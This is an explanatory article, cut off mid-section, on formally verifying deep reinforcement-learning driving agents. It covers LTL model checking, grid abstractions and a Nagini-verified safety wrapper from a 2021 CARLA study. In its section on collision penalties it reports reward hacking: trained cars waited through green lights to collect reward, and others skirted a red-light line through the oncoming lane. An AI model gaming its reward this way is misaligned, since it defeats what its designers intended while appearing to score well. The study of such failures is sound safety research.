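# Verifying the safety of deep reinforcement-learning driving agents: what logic can prove and what learned behaviour leaves open

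## Learned driving agents and what it means to verify them

Engineers can make an automated car brake at red lights by writing a rule or by training a neural network until it does so. *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving* (Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta, 2021) used a written rule that sets the brake to 1.0 and the throttle and steering to 0 at a red light. A neural network instead takes in numbers such as the car's speed and the state of the light, combines them with thousands or millions of learned weights, and outputs a brake command. The network may brake at every red light in every test, but it contains no written rule for red lights, and nobody can find the rule by reading the weights.

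Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case, or else to find a case where it fails. Its traditional subjects are programs such as the red-light rule. Networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error with a numerical score, are a newer and harder subject. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) surveys work on verifying them. Much of the difficulty comes from how these networks learn.

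### Learning to drive by trial and error

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. For an agent that only had to drive straight, Gangopadhyay and colleagues used a state of four numbers: the distance to the next target point, the distance from the lane centre, the speed of the ego vehicle (the car the agent controls) and the distance to the car in front. The agent could accelerate, decelerate and steer slightly.

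The mapping from states to actions is the policy. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A central quantity is the Q-value, written Q(s, a): the return to expect, on average, from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

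DQN, short for deep Q-network, works with a finite list of actions, for example "brake", "coast" and "accelerate". The network takes the state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action, and the car executes the action with the highest:

a = argmax Q(s, a)

After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error

[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

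where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the reward was 1, γ is 0.99 and the best score in the new state is 50. The target is then 50.5, and if the network had estimated 48, training pushes that estimate upward. The target itself contains an estimate (in practice, one from a slightly older copy of the network), so DQN learns guesses partly from other guesses.

Steering angles and brake pressures do not come in short lists. DQN needs one output per action, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, and a continuous control has infinitely many. DDPG, deep deterministic policy gradient, gets around this with two networks. The actor, μ(s), outputs the action directly, say a steering value of 0.13. The critic estimates Q(s, a) for whatever action the actor proposes, and learns by shrinking

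[ r + γ · Q(s′, μ(s′)) − Q(s, a) ]²

The actor learns from the slope of the critic. Its weights θ move in the direction

average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_θ μ(s), taken at a = μ(s)

so that if the critic's score would rise with slightly harder braking in some state, the actor shifts toward braking slightly harder there.

During training, both kinds of agent must also try actions that look inferior, or they would never discover better ones. A DQN agent picks a random action some fraction of the time, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues lowered from 100% to 3%. A DDPG agent adds random noise to the actor's output. After training, engineers switch off this exploration, and in DDPG they also set the critic aside, so that only the actor drives. The verifier examines the resulting fixed function, which always gives the same action for the same observation.

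Nearly all of the trial and error takes place in simulation because an untrained policy crashes constantly. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of the same name, which supplies town layouts, buildings, vehicles, configurable sensors and weather, and metrics for scoring a drive. The sensors include cameras, lidar and radar, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and the traffic lights, stop signs and lane markings come automatically from map files. A server simulates the world, and the driving code connects to it as a client, reads observations and sends back throttle, brake and steering commands. CARLA can produce as many runs as time allows, but it is a large piece of software rather than a compact set of equations, so researchers who want to prove something about how a car moves normally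 write a separate, much simpler vehicle model.

### From Atari to the driving policies of 2026

Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where networks learned to play 1980s video games from raw screen pixels. They used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, although a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Lillicrap and colleagues introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) and included driving in the racing simulator TORCS among their test tasks. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) compared discrete and continuous actions on a TORCS track. The car with continuous actions followed a smooth curve through the bends, while the car with discrete actions jerked visibly.

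DQN and DDPG are now old by the field's standards. Most of the driving policies that did well on simulator benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Like DDPG, PPO trains an actor and a critic, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Training makes an action more likely when its result was better than the critic estimated, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

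The most prominent example is Gigaflow, a simulator and policy that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). One network of six million parameters controls every road user in a simulated world, up to 150 of them, and learns from all their experiences at once, which is known as self-play. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a network of two million parameters on 300 million samples in CARLA and, separately, on 500 million in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real traffic. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) worked toward reproducing Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They used networks of only 596,000 and 638,000 parameters,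 after larger ones had made little difference in early trials.

These networks are small by current AI standards, partly because they never see a camera image. They receive the positions and speeds of nearby objects, or a bird's-eye map, as if perception were already solved. Several 2026 projects use such a policy as a teacher for a second network that does work from images. The teacher in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has 2.7 million parameters. Camera-based students that learned from its actions needed roughly 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given driving score than reinforcement learning directly from pixels. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also begins with a PPO teacher, and the teacher in its successor, *TerraTransfer++* (2026), scores 94.19 out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 benchmark. Self-play may not be essential, since *DriveZero* (2026) compared a self-play teacher with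 one trained as the only learning car in traffic and found similar average performance. A proof about the teacher does not carry over to the student, because the student is a different network with different inputs.

Older agents are still easier to verify. The DQN for driving straight in the 2021 study has four inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, for a total of 2,400 weights and biases before the output layer, about one 2,500th of Gigaflow's count. Architecture also matters. Most formal methods in the overview of tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) handle plain feed-forward or convolutional networks, while one of the two networks from Tartu is a Transformer and the other carries a memory from step to step. PPO adds a smaller complication because its policy produces a distribution over actions, and someone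 has to decide which action to take from it once exploration is off. Jaeger and colleagues tried both the mode and the mean in an earlier policy and got slightly different driving, so a proof would also have to fix that choice.

### Why a collision penalty is not a guarantee

A large collision penalty does not guarantee that an agent learns to avoid collisions, because the penalty is only one term in the reward. The straight-driving agent of Gangopadhyay and colleagues received a collision penalty together with terms for lane position, speed, distance to the car ahead and distance to the target, plus a bonus for arriving. Training maximises the average total reward, which can be high even if the agent crashes in rare cases.

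Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100. Pulling out into a gap earns a reward of 5 but ends in a collision once in a hundred attempts, and waiting earns 3. The expected reward for pulling out is 5 − 1 = 4, so an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values pulls out. A penalty of 300 would reverse this decision, but under any finite penalty the agent would still accept a small enough probability of collision for the same gain. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full penalty.

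Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by randomising the reward weights during training and giving them to the network as inputs. When they lowered the weight on red lights in the trained policy, it became more likely to run red lights to achieve its other goals.

Q-values are imperfect estimates fitted to the states that came up in training, and taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours those that are too high. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* acknowledges that Q-learning is prone to overestimation, and reports that DDPG's estimates were accurate on simple tasks but worse on harder ones, even where the resulting policy was good. A high Q-value for "accelerate" is evidence only about what happened in similar training situations.

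A reward can also differ from the rule its designers had in mind. Jaeger and colleagues found that under an older, popular reward, cars sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Cars received reward continuously while standing still at red, and red phases in CARLA are long, so waiting through the short green phase increased their total reward. Sisask and colleagues modelled a traffic light as a coloured line across the entering lane, with a penalty for crossing it on red. Some of their cars drove round the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. In such cases, known as reward hacking, the agent does well on the reward as written without doing what its designers intended.

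Better reward design improves driving performance. Jaeger and colleagues rewarded only progress along the route and ended the episode at any major infraction, so that the best policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's metric. Their policy achieved a driving score of 64 out of 100 in CARLA, compared with 22 for the best earlier reinforcement-learning method. This is still well short of the reward's optimum, and the policy still had collisions.

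### Properties, tests and proofs

A proof needs a requirement precise enough to be true or false. The literature sorts requirements into two main kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the car never enters the junction on red". Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite recording of the drive shows it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the car reaches its destination". No finite recording can refute it, because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline, as in "the car arrives within ten minutes", makes it a safety property. Both kinds matter, since a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies most safety properties. Jaeger and colleagues encountered a similar problem with one combination of reward and training settings, where their policies got stuck not driving at all on many routes.

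Even running a red light is hard to define exactly. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car whose outline touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation when the light turns red while the car is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction. This accounted for about 84% of the violations they inspected. Anyone proving that the car "never runs a red light" would have to specify which definition they are using.

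Testing can support a safety property, but the results may not carry over to other traffic, and they limit the likely failure rate without ruling out failure. The Gigaflow policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents in a simulation set up to favour cautious driving, where the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that PPO planners trained by self-play with a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions in traffic made up of such planners. They did worse when a standard car-following formula controlled the other cars, and longer training did not close the gap. Even with the traffic held fixed, 3,000 independent runs without a collision show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in a thousand ends in a collision.

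Falsification is a smarter form of testing that searches for a run that breaks the property. It is good at finding faults, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) stresses that failing to find a violation does not show that the property holds. The advantage of a proof is that it covers every case in a stated set, even an infinite one such as "all speeds between 5 and 15 m/s", but it holds only for the set, property and model it specifies.

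A verification tool can return one of three verdicts. "Safe" means it has proved that the property holds. "Counterexample" means it has found a specific input or run that violates the property, which engineers can replay and inspect. "Unknown" means it has done neither, usually because time ran out or the method was too coarse. A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system, and complete if it always returns either "safe" or "counterexample".

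A verifier that tracks only ranges can fail to prove true properties. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the expression x − x is always zero, but the verifier calculates that both terms lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is an over-approximation because it contains the true answer as well as values that cannot occur. The verifier can soundly prove that the result stays below 2, but it returns "unknown" for whether the result stays below 0.5, even though it does. Methods that push ranges through a neural network lose precision in the same way at each layer. Exact methods avoid this loss by splitting the problem into cases. The most common network unit, the ReLU, passes positive inputs on and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit can double the number of cases, and 96 units allow up to 2⁹⁶ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without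 checking them individually, but the worst case is still exponential, so a method that is complete in theory may still time out.

For safety purposes soundness is the one to insist on. An "unknown" costs effort, whereas a false "safe" may cost a crash.

### The program, the network, and the network in a car

Claims that "the driving agent has been verified" can refer to proofs about quite different objects. Consider a car approaching a stationary vehicle.

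The proof may be about the program around the agent. Many designs place the network inside a safety wrapper (also called a shield), ordinary code that checks the situation and overrides the network's action when a rule requires it. One can then prove that whenever the measured gap is at or below a threshold of, say, 10 m, the program commands full braking. Gangopadhyay and colleagues proved statements of this type in CARLA-based work, starting from rules in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements on sequences of true-or-false facts. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds however bad the network is. It does assume that the measured gap is the real one.

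A proof may instead be about the network alone. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move forward, left or right and has an obstacle directly ahead. The property is that "forward" never gets the highest score for any sensor reading within a set distance of the nominal one. For a driving agent, the property might be that the network chooses full braking for every gap up to 10 m and every speed up to 12 m/s. This step-wise verification covers infinitely many inputs, but only the network's choice at a single moment, not what the car does next.

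Neither proof rules out a crash. A car travelling at 12 m/s needs 12 m to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second. If it starts braking 10 m from the stationary vehicle, as the program or the network provably commands, it hits the vehicle at nearly 5 m/s.

To rule that out, a proof has to cover the network together with a vehicle model and show that no run from any starting state in some set ever reaches a collision. This is called closed-loop verification. The network's action changes the state, the new state determines the next action, and small errors can compound, so Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at each single step may still become unsafe over a long horizon. The usual approach computes an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is all the states the car could be in after one step, after two, and so on. The excess tends to grow with every step,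 so proofs over long stretches of driving take a lot of computation and often end in "unknown". Even a successful proof applies to the real car only as far as the vehicle model matches it.

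## Why properties over true-or-false propositions can be proved

The proof about the program is by far the easiest of these, largely because the program's inputs are propositions, statements that are either true or false at each time step. The red-light rule, for example, depends on whether the light is red, not on the car's exact speed or position. Gangopadhyay and colleagues wrote their driving rules with propositions such as "the light is red", "the gap to the vehicle ahead is safe" and "the ego vehicle is not moving".

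Sensors deliver numbers, so code must decide which propositions are true, a step called labelling. In the 2021 program, one method computes the distance to each vehicle ahead and sets a hazard flag if the distance is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 10 m, gaps of 9.9 m and 0.2 m get the same label, and a gap of 10.1 m gets a different one. Mathematically, labelling is a function that maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. It turns a whole drive into a sequence of such sets, called a trace. The number of states need not be finite, and *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) defines labelling for systems whose states are vectors of real numbers.

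### The red-light rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements on traces. It combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being correct is not enough*, give exact definitions, which amount to the following for a formula evaluated at step t:

| Operator | Written | Condition |
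| --- | --- | --- |
| next | ○p | p holds at step t + 1 |
| eventually | ◇p | p holds at step t or some later step |
| always | □p | p holds at step t and every later step |
| until | p U q | q holds at step t or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| release | p R q | q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never does |

The red-light rule then becomes

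□(¬red ∧ ○red → ○(¬red R stop))

If the light is not red at one step but is red at the next, the car must be stopped from that next step for as long as the light stays red. This rule needs a form of the "release" operator, because "until" would also require the light to change eventually, which the car cannot make happen. Ordinary release also requires the car to be stopped during the first step of green. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use a modified version that drops this requirement as soon as the light changes.

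The meaning of the formula depends on the labelling. If "stop" means that the car is stationary, any car that is moving when the light turns red breaks the rule, because it cannot come to rest within one step. Gangopadhyay and colleagues explain that the car should start braking and come to a stop, and in their code "stop" corresponds to the full-braking command. A program can satisfy the rule with that labelling, but the rule then covers which command the program issues rather than how the car moves.

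The formula also has a gap, because it applies only when the light changes to red. If a run begins with the light already red, the formula allows the car to drive through. Anevlavis and colleagues point out that any LTL specification of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" provides no information about the guarantee once the assumption fails. The simpler formula □(red → stop) would close the gap. A verification tool would not detect the gap, because it only tries to prove the formula it is given.

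### Searching for a bad run

Given a system with finitely many states, known starting states, known transitions between states and a labelling, model checking decides whether every run of the system satisfies an LTL formula. The runs are infinitely long, and there are usually infinitely many of them, so they cannot be checked one by one. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) sets out the standard procedure, which is to look for a single run that breaks the formula.

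It begins by negating the formula and translating the result into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts exactly the traces that violate the original rule. For the red-light rule, in a version that frees the car at the first step of green, four states are enough:

- Start: the light has been red at every step so far.
- Clear: the light is not red at the current step.
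- Held: the light has turned red, and the car has been stopped at every step since.
- Broken: the car was not stopped at some step after the light turned red. The automaton never leaves this state.

The next step is to pair the automaton's states with the system's. Suppose a program commands braking whenever the light is red and driving otherwise, and the light may change at any step. This system has two states, red with braking and green with driving, so pairing them with the automaton's four states gives eight possible pairs. Only three can occur: red with braking in Start, green with driving in Clear, and red with braking in Held. None contains Broken, which proves the property for runs of any length and every possible sequence of light changes.

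If the program mistakenly uses the light's colour from the previous step, the system can go from green with driving to red with driving, which moves the automaton from Clear to Broken. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample: green with driving, red with driving, then red with braking forever. This kind of run is called a lasso because it has a finite beginning followed by a cycle. If a finite system violates an LTL formula, it has a violating run of this shape, so the search always ends. For a safety property, the beginning already contains the violation. For a liveness property such as "the car eventually arrives", the violation lies in the cycle, which repeats forever without the car arriving.

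Anevlavis and colleagues give the worst-case running time as proportional to

|K| · |φ| · 2^|φ|

where |K| is the number of states in the system and |φ| is the length of the formula, counted as its number of distinct subformulae. The time is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. The red-light rule has nine subformulae, from "red" and "stop" up to the whole formula, so the factor for the formula is 9 × 512 = 4,608, although the automaton above needed only four states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) considers this kind of bound reasonable because specifications are usually short. In complexity theory, LTL model checking counts as PSPACE-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case, but Hasanbeig notes that the tools perform relatively well in practice.

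### The property and the system

Ten true-or-false propositions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If a program's decisions depend only on these ten, a verifier has at most 1,024 cases to check. Allowing any combination to follow any other gives about a million transitions, which a computer can still check easily. A proof that covers all of them holds whatever the traffic does and needs no vehicle model.

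These properties can be proved because the program treats any two situations with the same labels in the same way. It brakes fully at 9.9 m and at 0.2 m, so checking "the gap is unsafe" once covers both. A network that reads distance and speed as numbers has, in principle, a continuum of possible inputs, and it may respond differently to inputs with the same labels. It might brake at 9.9 m and 9.7 m but not at 9.8 m. In practice, a computer stores each input with finite precision, but two 32-bit numbers still have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion per second.

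Requirements are no harder to write down for networks than for written rules. If the proposition "far" means that the gap is at least 5 m, then "never closer than 5 metres" is □far in both cases, which is shorter than the red-light rule.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Manganaris and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic, does not even need the separate proposition. Its basic statements compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. The requirement that the gap stay at 5 m or more for the next minute is

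□[0,60] (gap ≥ 5)

An STL formula is true or false of a given drive, but it also has a robustness value that measures by how much the drive satisfies or violates it. For this formula, the value is the smallest gap during the minute, in metres, minus 5. A drive whose smallest gap is 6.2 m scores 1.2, and one whose smallest gap is 4 m scores −1.

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, applied STL to two policies trained with PPO, one for the racing game *Mario Kart* and one for a small mobile robot. They recorded 100 runs of the racing policy, computed a robustness value for each run and rule, and used the results to change the reward and retrain. Across six rules in the two settings, the rate at which runs satisfied the rules rose by an average of 43.8%. Sakano and colleagues call the method verification, but it is testing in the sense used here, because it scores recorded runs without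 examining the network. They explicitly leave aside how well those runs cover rare events, and the method does not prove that either policy meets its formal requirements.

Replacing the network with a written rule does not make "never closer than 5 metres" easy to prove either. A proof about distance still needs a vehicle model and has to cover a continuum of speeds, as with the car that braked 10 m from a stationary vehicle. The written rule simplifies only the controller's part of the proof.

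### Finite but too large, continuous but provable

A finite system can still be too large to search. Each additional proposition can double the number of states, so a hundred propositions allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Adding components also multiplies the number of states. Twenty vehicles that can each be in one of 50 positions have 50²⁰, or roughly 10³⁴, joint states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* identifies this state explosion problem as the main obstacle, a much greater one than the length of the formula.

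Krishna and Trivedi list several ways to reduce this problem. Symmetry reduction, for example, avoids separately examining states that differ only by a swap of two identical components, and symbolic model checking represents large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. Such techniques made tools like SPIN and NuSMV mature enough for industrial use on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. The techniques help most when a system has a lot of structure to exploit. Marzari and colleagues still describe the combination of system and LTL automaton as intractable for reinforcement-learning policies in environments with many dimensions or over long horizons.

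Some continuous systems, on the other hand, are provable without any approximation. A timed automaton has a finite number of modes plus clocks that all run at the same rate. It may reset a clock to zero or compare it with a whole number. Krishna and Trivedi use the example of a login procedure with five modes and one clock, in which the user has 60 time units to enter a password. The clock can take infinitely many values, but most differences between them have no effect. Values of 12.3 and 12.8 both lie between the same whole numbers, so every comparison gives the same result now and will do so in the same order later. Grouping equivalent values produces a finite number of regions. For n clocks and a largest constant K, the number of regions is at most

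modes · n! · 2ⁿ · (2K + 2)ⁿ

which for the login procedure is 5 · 1 · 2 · 122 = 1,220. Ordinary model checking can handle these, and the answer is exact.

Clocks are a special kind of continuous quantity because they advance at a constant rate, whereas a car's position changes at a rate that depends on its speed, and its speed changes at a rate that depends on the brakes. Hybrid automata allow such behaviour by attaching differential equations to each mode. For hybrid automata in general, the verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always terminate with the right answer. Krishna and Trivedi's proof needs only variables that grow at constant rates, one of them twice as fast as the rest. It encodes a whole number c as the real value 1/2ᶜ, so a single bounded variable can represent an arbitrarily large number and the automaton can imitate any computer program. A general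 method for checking such automata would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for all hybrid systems, but particular systems may still have short proofs. For example, a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at any speed v up to 12 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to stop. That is at most 12 metres, so if the car starts with a gap of more than 12 metres, it never hits the vehicle. This one inequality covers infinitely many starting states and every instant of the motion. The timed automata show that discrete abstractions of some continuous systems keep meaningful expressiveness. Sakano and colleagues say that such abstractions lose it in continuous, high-dimensional spaces, which is a fair description of the difficulty at scale.

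### When a proof on a grid holds for real motion

Most driving problems are neither finite nor simple enough for one inequality. A common approach is to divide the continuous states into cells, treat each cell as one state of a finite system and run a model checker on that system. For the result to carry over to the real motion, each real starting state must lie in a starting cell, and whenever the car can move from one state to another in a single step, the grid must have a transition between the corresponding cells. Each cell's labels must also agree with those of the states it contains, which takes care at boundaries. If the minimum safe gap is 5 m and a cell covers gaps from 0 to 10 m, a safety proof has to treat the entire cell as too close.

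Under these conditions, every trace of the real system is also a trace of the grid, so if no grid trace violates the formula, no real trace does either. The grid is an over-approximation, and its additional traces, which no car could follow, can cause false alarms. If the real system can also match every step of the grid, the two are bisimilar and satisfy the same LTL formulas, so any counterexample found on the grid is real. The regions of a timed automaton have this property, but a grid over distances and speeds usually does not.

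In this example, the gap is at least 30 m and less than 40 m, the closing speed is at least 10 m/s and less than 15 m/s, and there are two steps of one second each. The grid has cells 10 m wide.

| | True gap (m) | Gap according to the grid (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| After 1 s | 15 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| After 2 s | 0 to 20 | −5 to 20 |

Since the closing speed stays below 15 m/s, the true gap shrinks by less than 30 m in two seconds and stays above zero. After one second the gap is still more than 15 m, but the grid records only that it is in the 10 to 20 m cell or the 20 to 30 m cell. The model checker therefore has to allow for a gap of 10 m at the start of the second step. At a closing speed of almost 15 m/s, that gap would fall to almost −5 m, so the model checker reports a possible collision that cannot happen.

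Such a false alarm can show where the grid is too coarse. Splitting the 10–20 m cell at 15 m removes the false alarm, because the second step then starts from 15 m or more. Krishna and Trivedi mention counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which automates this idea by using counterexamples to refine the model and then repeating the check.

A grid that misses some real steps is more dangerous, because it can produce a false "safe". Suppose an engineer computes each transition only from the centre of a cell. From the centre of the starting cell, at 35 m and 12.5 m/s, the car reaches 22.5 m after one second, which is in the cell from 20 to 30 m. The next step is computed from the centre of that cell, 25 m, and ends at 12.5 m. This grid appears to prove that the car never comes within 5 m. But a car that starts 30 m away and closes at 14 m/s is at 16 m after one second and at 2 m after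 two. A proof about the grid holds for the real car only if the grid matches everything the car can do, and this is also true for agents trained on a grid from the outset.

The match also has to cover the time between steps. In this example the gap only shrinks, so checking it at the end of each second is enough. But a vehicle that crosses the lane within a second could hit the car and leave the lane before the next step, and a grid that compares states only at whole seconds would miss the collision.

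Finer cells reduce false alarms but increase the number of cells, which is the trade-off Hasanbeig describes between accuracy and the curse of dimensionality. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by four for two inputs, gap and speed, and by sixteen for the four inputs of the straight-driving agent from 2021. At 100 cells per input, that agent would need 100 million cells. If a network is driving, the transitions out of a cell depend on every action the network might output anywhere inside it, and computing those actions exactly is NP-hard for common types of network.

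## A proved program around unproved agents: the 2021 CARLA study

Gangopadhyay and colleagues divided driving into five manoeuvres, among them driving straight and changing lane, and trained both a DQN agent and a DDPG agent for each. An ordinary Python program decides which agent drives at any moment and overrides that agent when a traffic rule requires it. Their proof covers this program but not the networks, and the agents only had to meet some simple guarantees.

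At every time step, the program sets its true-or-false flags from the measurements and selects a manoeuvre, so the agent that has learned to change lanes never decides whether to do so. If a rule requires the car to stop, the program commands full braking. Otherwise, it gives the agent for the selected manoeuvre its own short list of measurements and sends that agent's action to the car.

The agents can therefore be small, like the DQN for driving straight, which has two hidden layers. Their throttle and steering ranges are also limited, whatever the input or weights. A DQN agent cannot command more throttle than the highest value on its list of actions. A DDPG actor usually ends in a function such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If the code multiplies that output by 0.1, the steering value always stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

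Such limits are useful guarantees that take no effort to prove, but they restrict only the agent's commands, not the car's motion. A small throttle setting can still bring a car to a high speed if the agent holds it long enough, and a slight steering angle takes a fast car out of its lane within seconds.

### How Nagini proves an assertion

For the proof, Gangopadhyay and colleagues used ETH Zurich's *Nagini*, an automatic verifier for Python programs with type annotations. Nagini checks assertions, which are lines in a program that state a condition, for example that the brake value equals 1.0. In normal testing, Python evaluates the condition for the values that occur in one run. Nagini tries to prove that the condition holds for all values that could occur.

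To do this, Nagini translates the program into Viper, a simpler language designed for verification. Viper's tools then use a solver called Z3 to check whether the program can reach each assertion with values that make its condition false. If no such values exist, the assertion holds in every execution. The verifier reasons about formulas that stand for all possible values at once, whereas the model checking described earlier goes through a graph of states.

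A method's contract consists of a precondition that the caller must establish and a postcondition that the method must deliver. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) describes how Viper checks a call against the called method's contract, without needing the method's body. This is convenient when a program calls a neural network, because the network's contract can be as weak as "returns some action", and anything proved from that contract holds for every possible network.

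Nagini also tracks which method has permission to read or write each piece of data. Each attribute of an object has only one permission, so while a method holds the permission for the brake value, no other part of the verified program can change it. Without this check, a parallel thread could reset the brake between the line that sets it and the line that asserts it.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues wrote five rules in LTL, translated them into assertions and used Nagini to prove them in 50.71 seconds. They reported a problem size of 18,477 clauses. A clause in this kind of logic is normally a group of simple conditions, at least one of which must be true, and solvers regularly handle far larger problems.

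### The safe-distance rule

The rule about distance has much the same structure as the red-light rule. If the gap ahead was safe and no longer is, the car must not move forward until the gap is safe again or the program triggers a lane change. In symbols, this amounts to

□(safe ∧ ○¬safe → ○(stop W (safe ∨ change)))

The operator W, "weak until", works like "until" except that the awaited event need not ever happen. It is the modified "release" of the red-light rule with its two sides swapped. Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the program:

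| Part of the rule | Meaning | Counterpart in the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| □ | at every time step | the program calls the same method at every step |
| safe ∧ ○¬safe | the gap was safe and no longer is | the hazard flag is true |
| stop | the car does not move forward | the brake value equals 1.0 |
| W (safe ∨ change) | until the gap is safe or a lane change begins | the program skips the override if the flag is false or a lane change is under way |

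A sketch in Python, much shorter than the program in the study, makes the logic visible:

```python
hazard = gap <= THRESHOLD
if hazard and not change_lane:
    throttle, steer, brake = 0.0, 0.0, 1.0
else:
    throttle, steer, brake = agent_action
Assert(Implies(hazard and not change_lane, brake == 1.0))
```

The first line is the labelling, which reduces a distance to a flag. The `if` line determines whether the program or the agent controls the car, so the solver only has to check two cases. In the `if` branch, the program has just set the brake to 1.0, so the assertion holds. In the `else` branch, the condition "hazard and not change_lane" is false, so there is nothing to prove, whatever the agent's action contains.

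The formula has the same weakness as the red-light rule, because it applies only when the gap changes from safe to unsafe. With a threshold of 10 m, a car that starts 8 m behind a stationary vehicle could accelerate into it, and the run would still satisfy the formula trivially (or "vacuously", as logicians say).

The program tests the flag itself and ignores its earlier value, so it brakes at 8 m from the first step. It satisfies a stricter formula:

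□(¬safe ∧ ¬change → stop)

Any run that satisfies this formula also satisfies the original one, because the car is stopped at every step where the gap is unsafe and no lane change is under way. The original formula also allows some runs that this one rules out, such as the run that starts too close. Another is a run in which the car begins a lane change at 9 m, abandons it a moment later while the gap is still unsafe, and keeps driving. The original formula allows this because starting the lane change ended the obligation to stop, and a new obligation arises only after the gap has been safe again, whereas the stricter formula requires the car to stop as soon as it abandons the lane change.

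The weakness of the formula therefore does no harm in this program, but a new program written from the five formulas alone could overlook hazards present at the start and still pass verification. Checking that a contract matches its intent is a separate task from verifying the code against it. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a language model writes both Nagini contracts and the Python code to match them, and also acts as a strict reviewer of whether the contract fits the original requirement.

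Even with the stricter formula, five further premises lie between the proved assertions and a drive without collisions.

### The distance flag matches the road

The proof takes the flag's value as given. If the flag is false when a vehicle is 3 m ahead, the program lets the agent drive on, and the assertion still holds.

A flag can be wrong even in a simulator that has the exact position of every object, because "distance" can be measured in several ways. CARLA's *Python API reference* describes two settings for the distance that simulated traffic keeps from the vehicle in front, one measured from bumper to bumper and one from centre to centre. For two cars 4.5 m long, a distance of 10 m between centres leaves 5.5 m between bumpers. According to their list of changes, CARLA's developers improved vehicle detection in their example agents so that it also takes the vehicles' outlines into account.

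Traffic lights raise a similar problem. CARLA has a function that returns the state of the light affecting a vehicle, or "green" if no light affects it. A light affects a vehicle only inside the light's zone, so a program that uses this function would label a distant red light as green until the car entered the zone. If the zone began 5 m before the line, the program would detect the red light too late for a car at 12 m/s to stop, yet the red-light assertion would hold at every step.

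Nagini could also prove only a limited amount about how the flag was calculated. According to ETH Zurich's current documentation, Nagini by default treats decimal numbers as abstract values and every operation on them as an unknown function, so it can prove almost nothing about them. One option treats them as exact real numbers and ignores rounding. Another models 32-bit arithmetic faithfully, but the verifier then usually takes very long or never finishes. A proof that starts from a true-or-false flag avoids this difficulty because the solver considers both values, but for the same reason it provides no evidence that the code computed the distance correctly.

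On a real road, the distance would come from cameras, radar or lidar, so their errors would affect the flag. A flag based on distances to vehicles also does not account for a fallen tree. The 50.71-second proof covers none of this, though engineers can test all of it and may be able to prove parts of the geometry with a suitable treatment of numbers.

### Full braking keeps the car from moving forward

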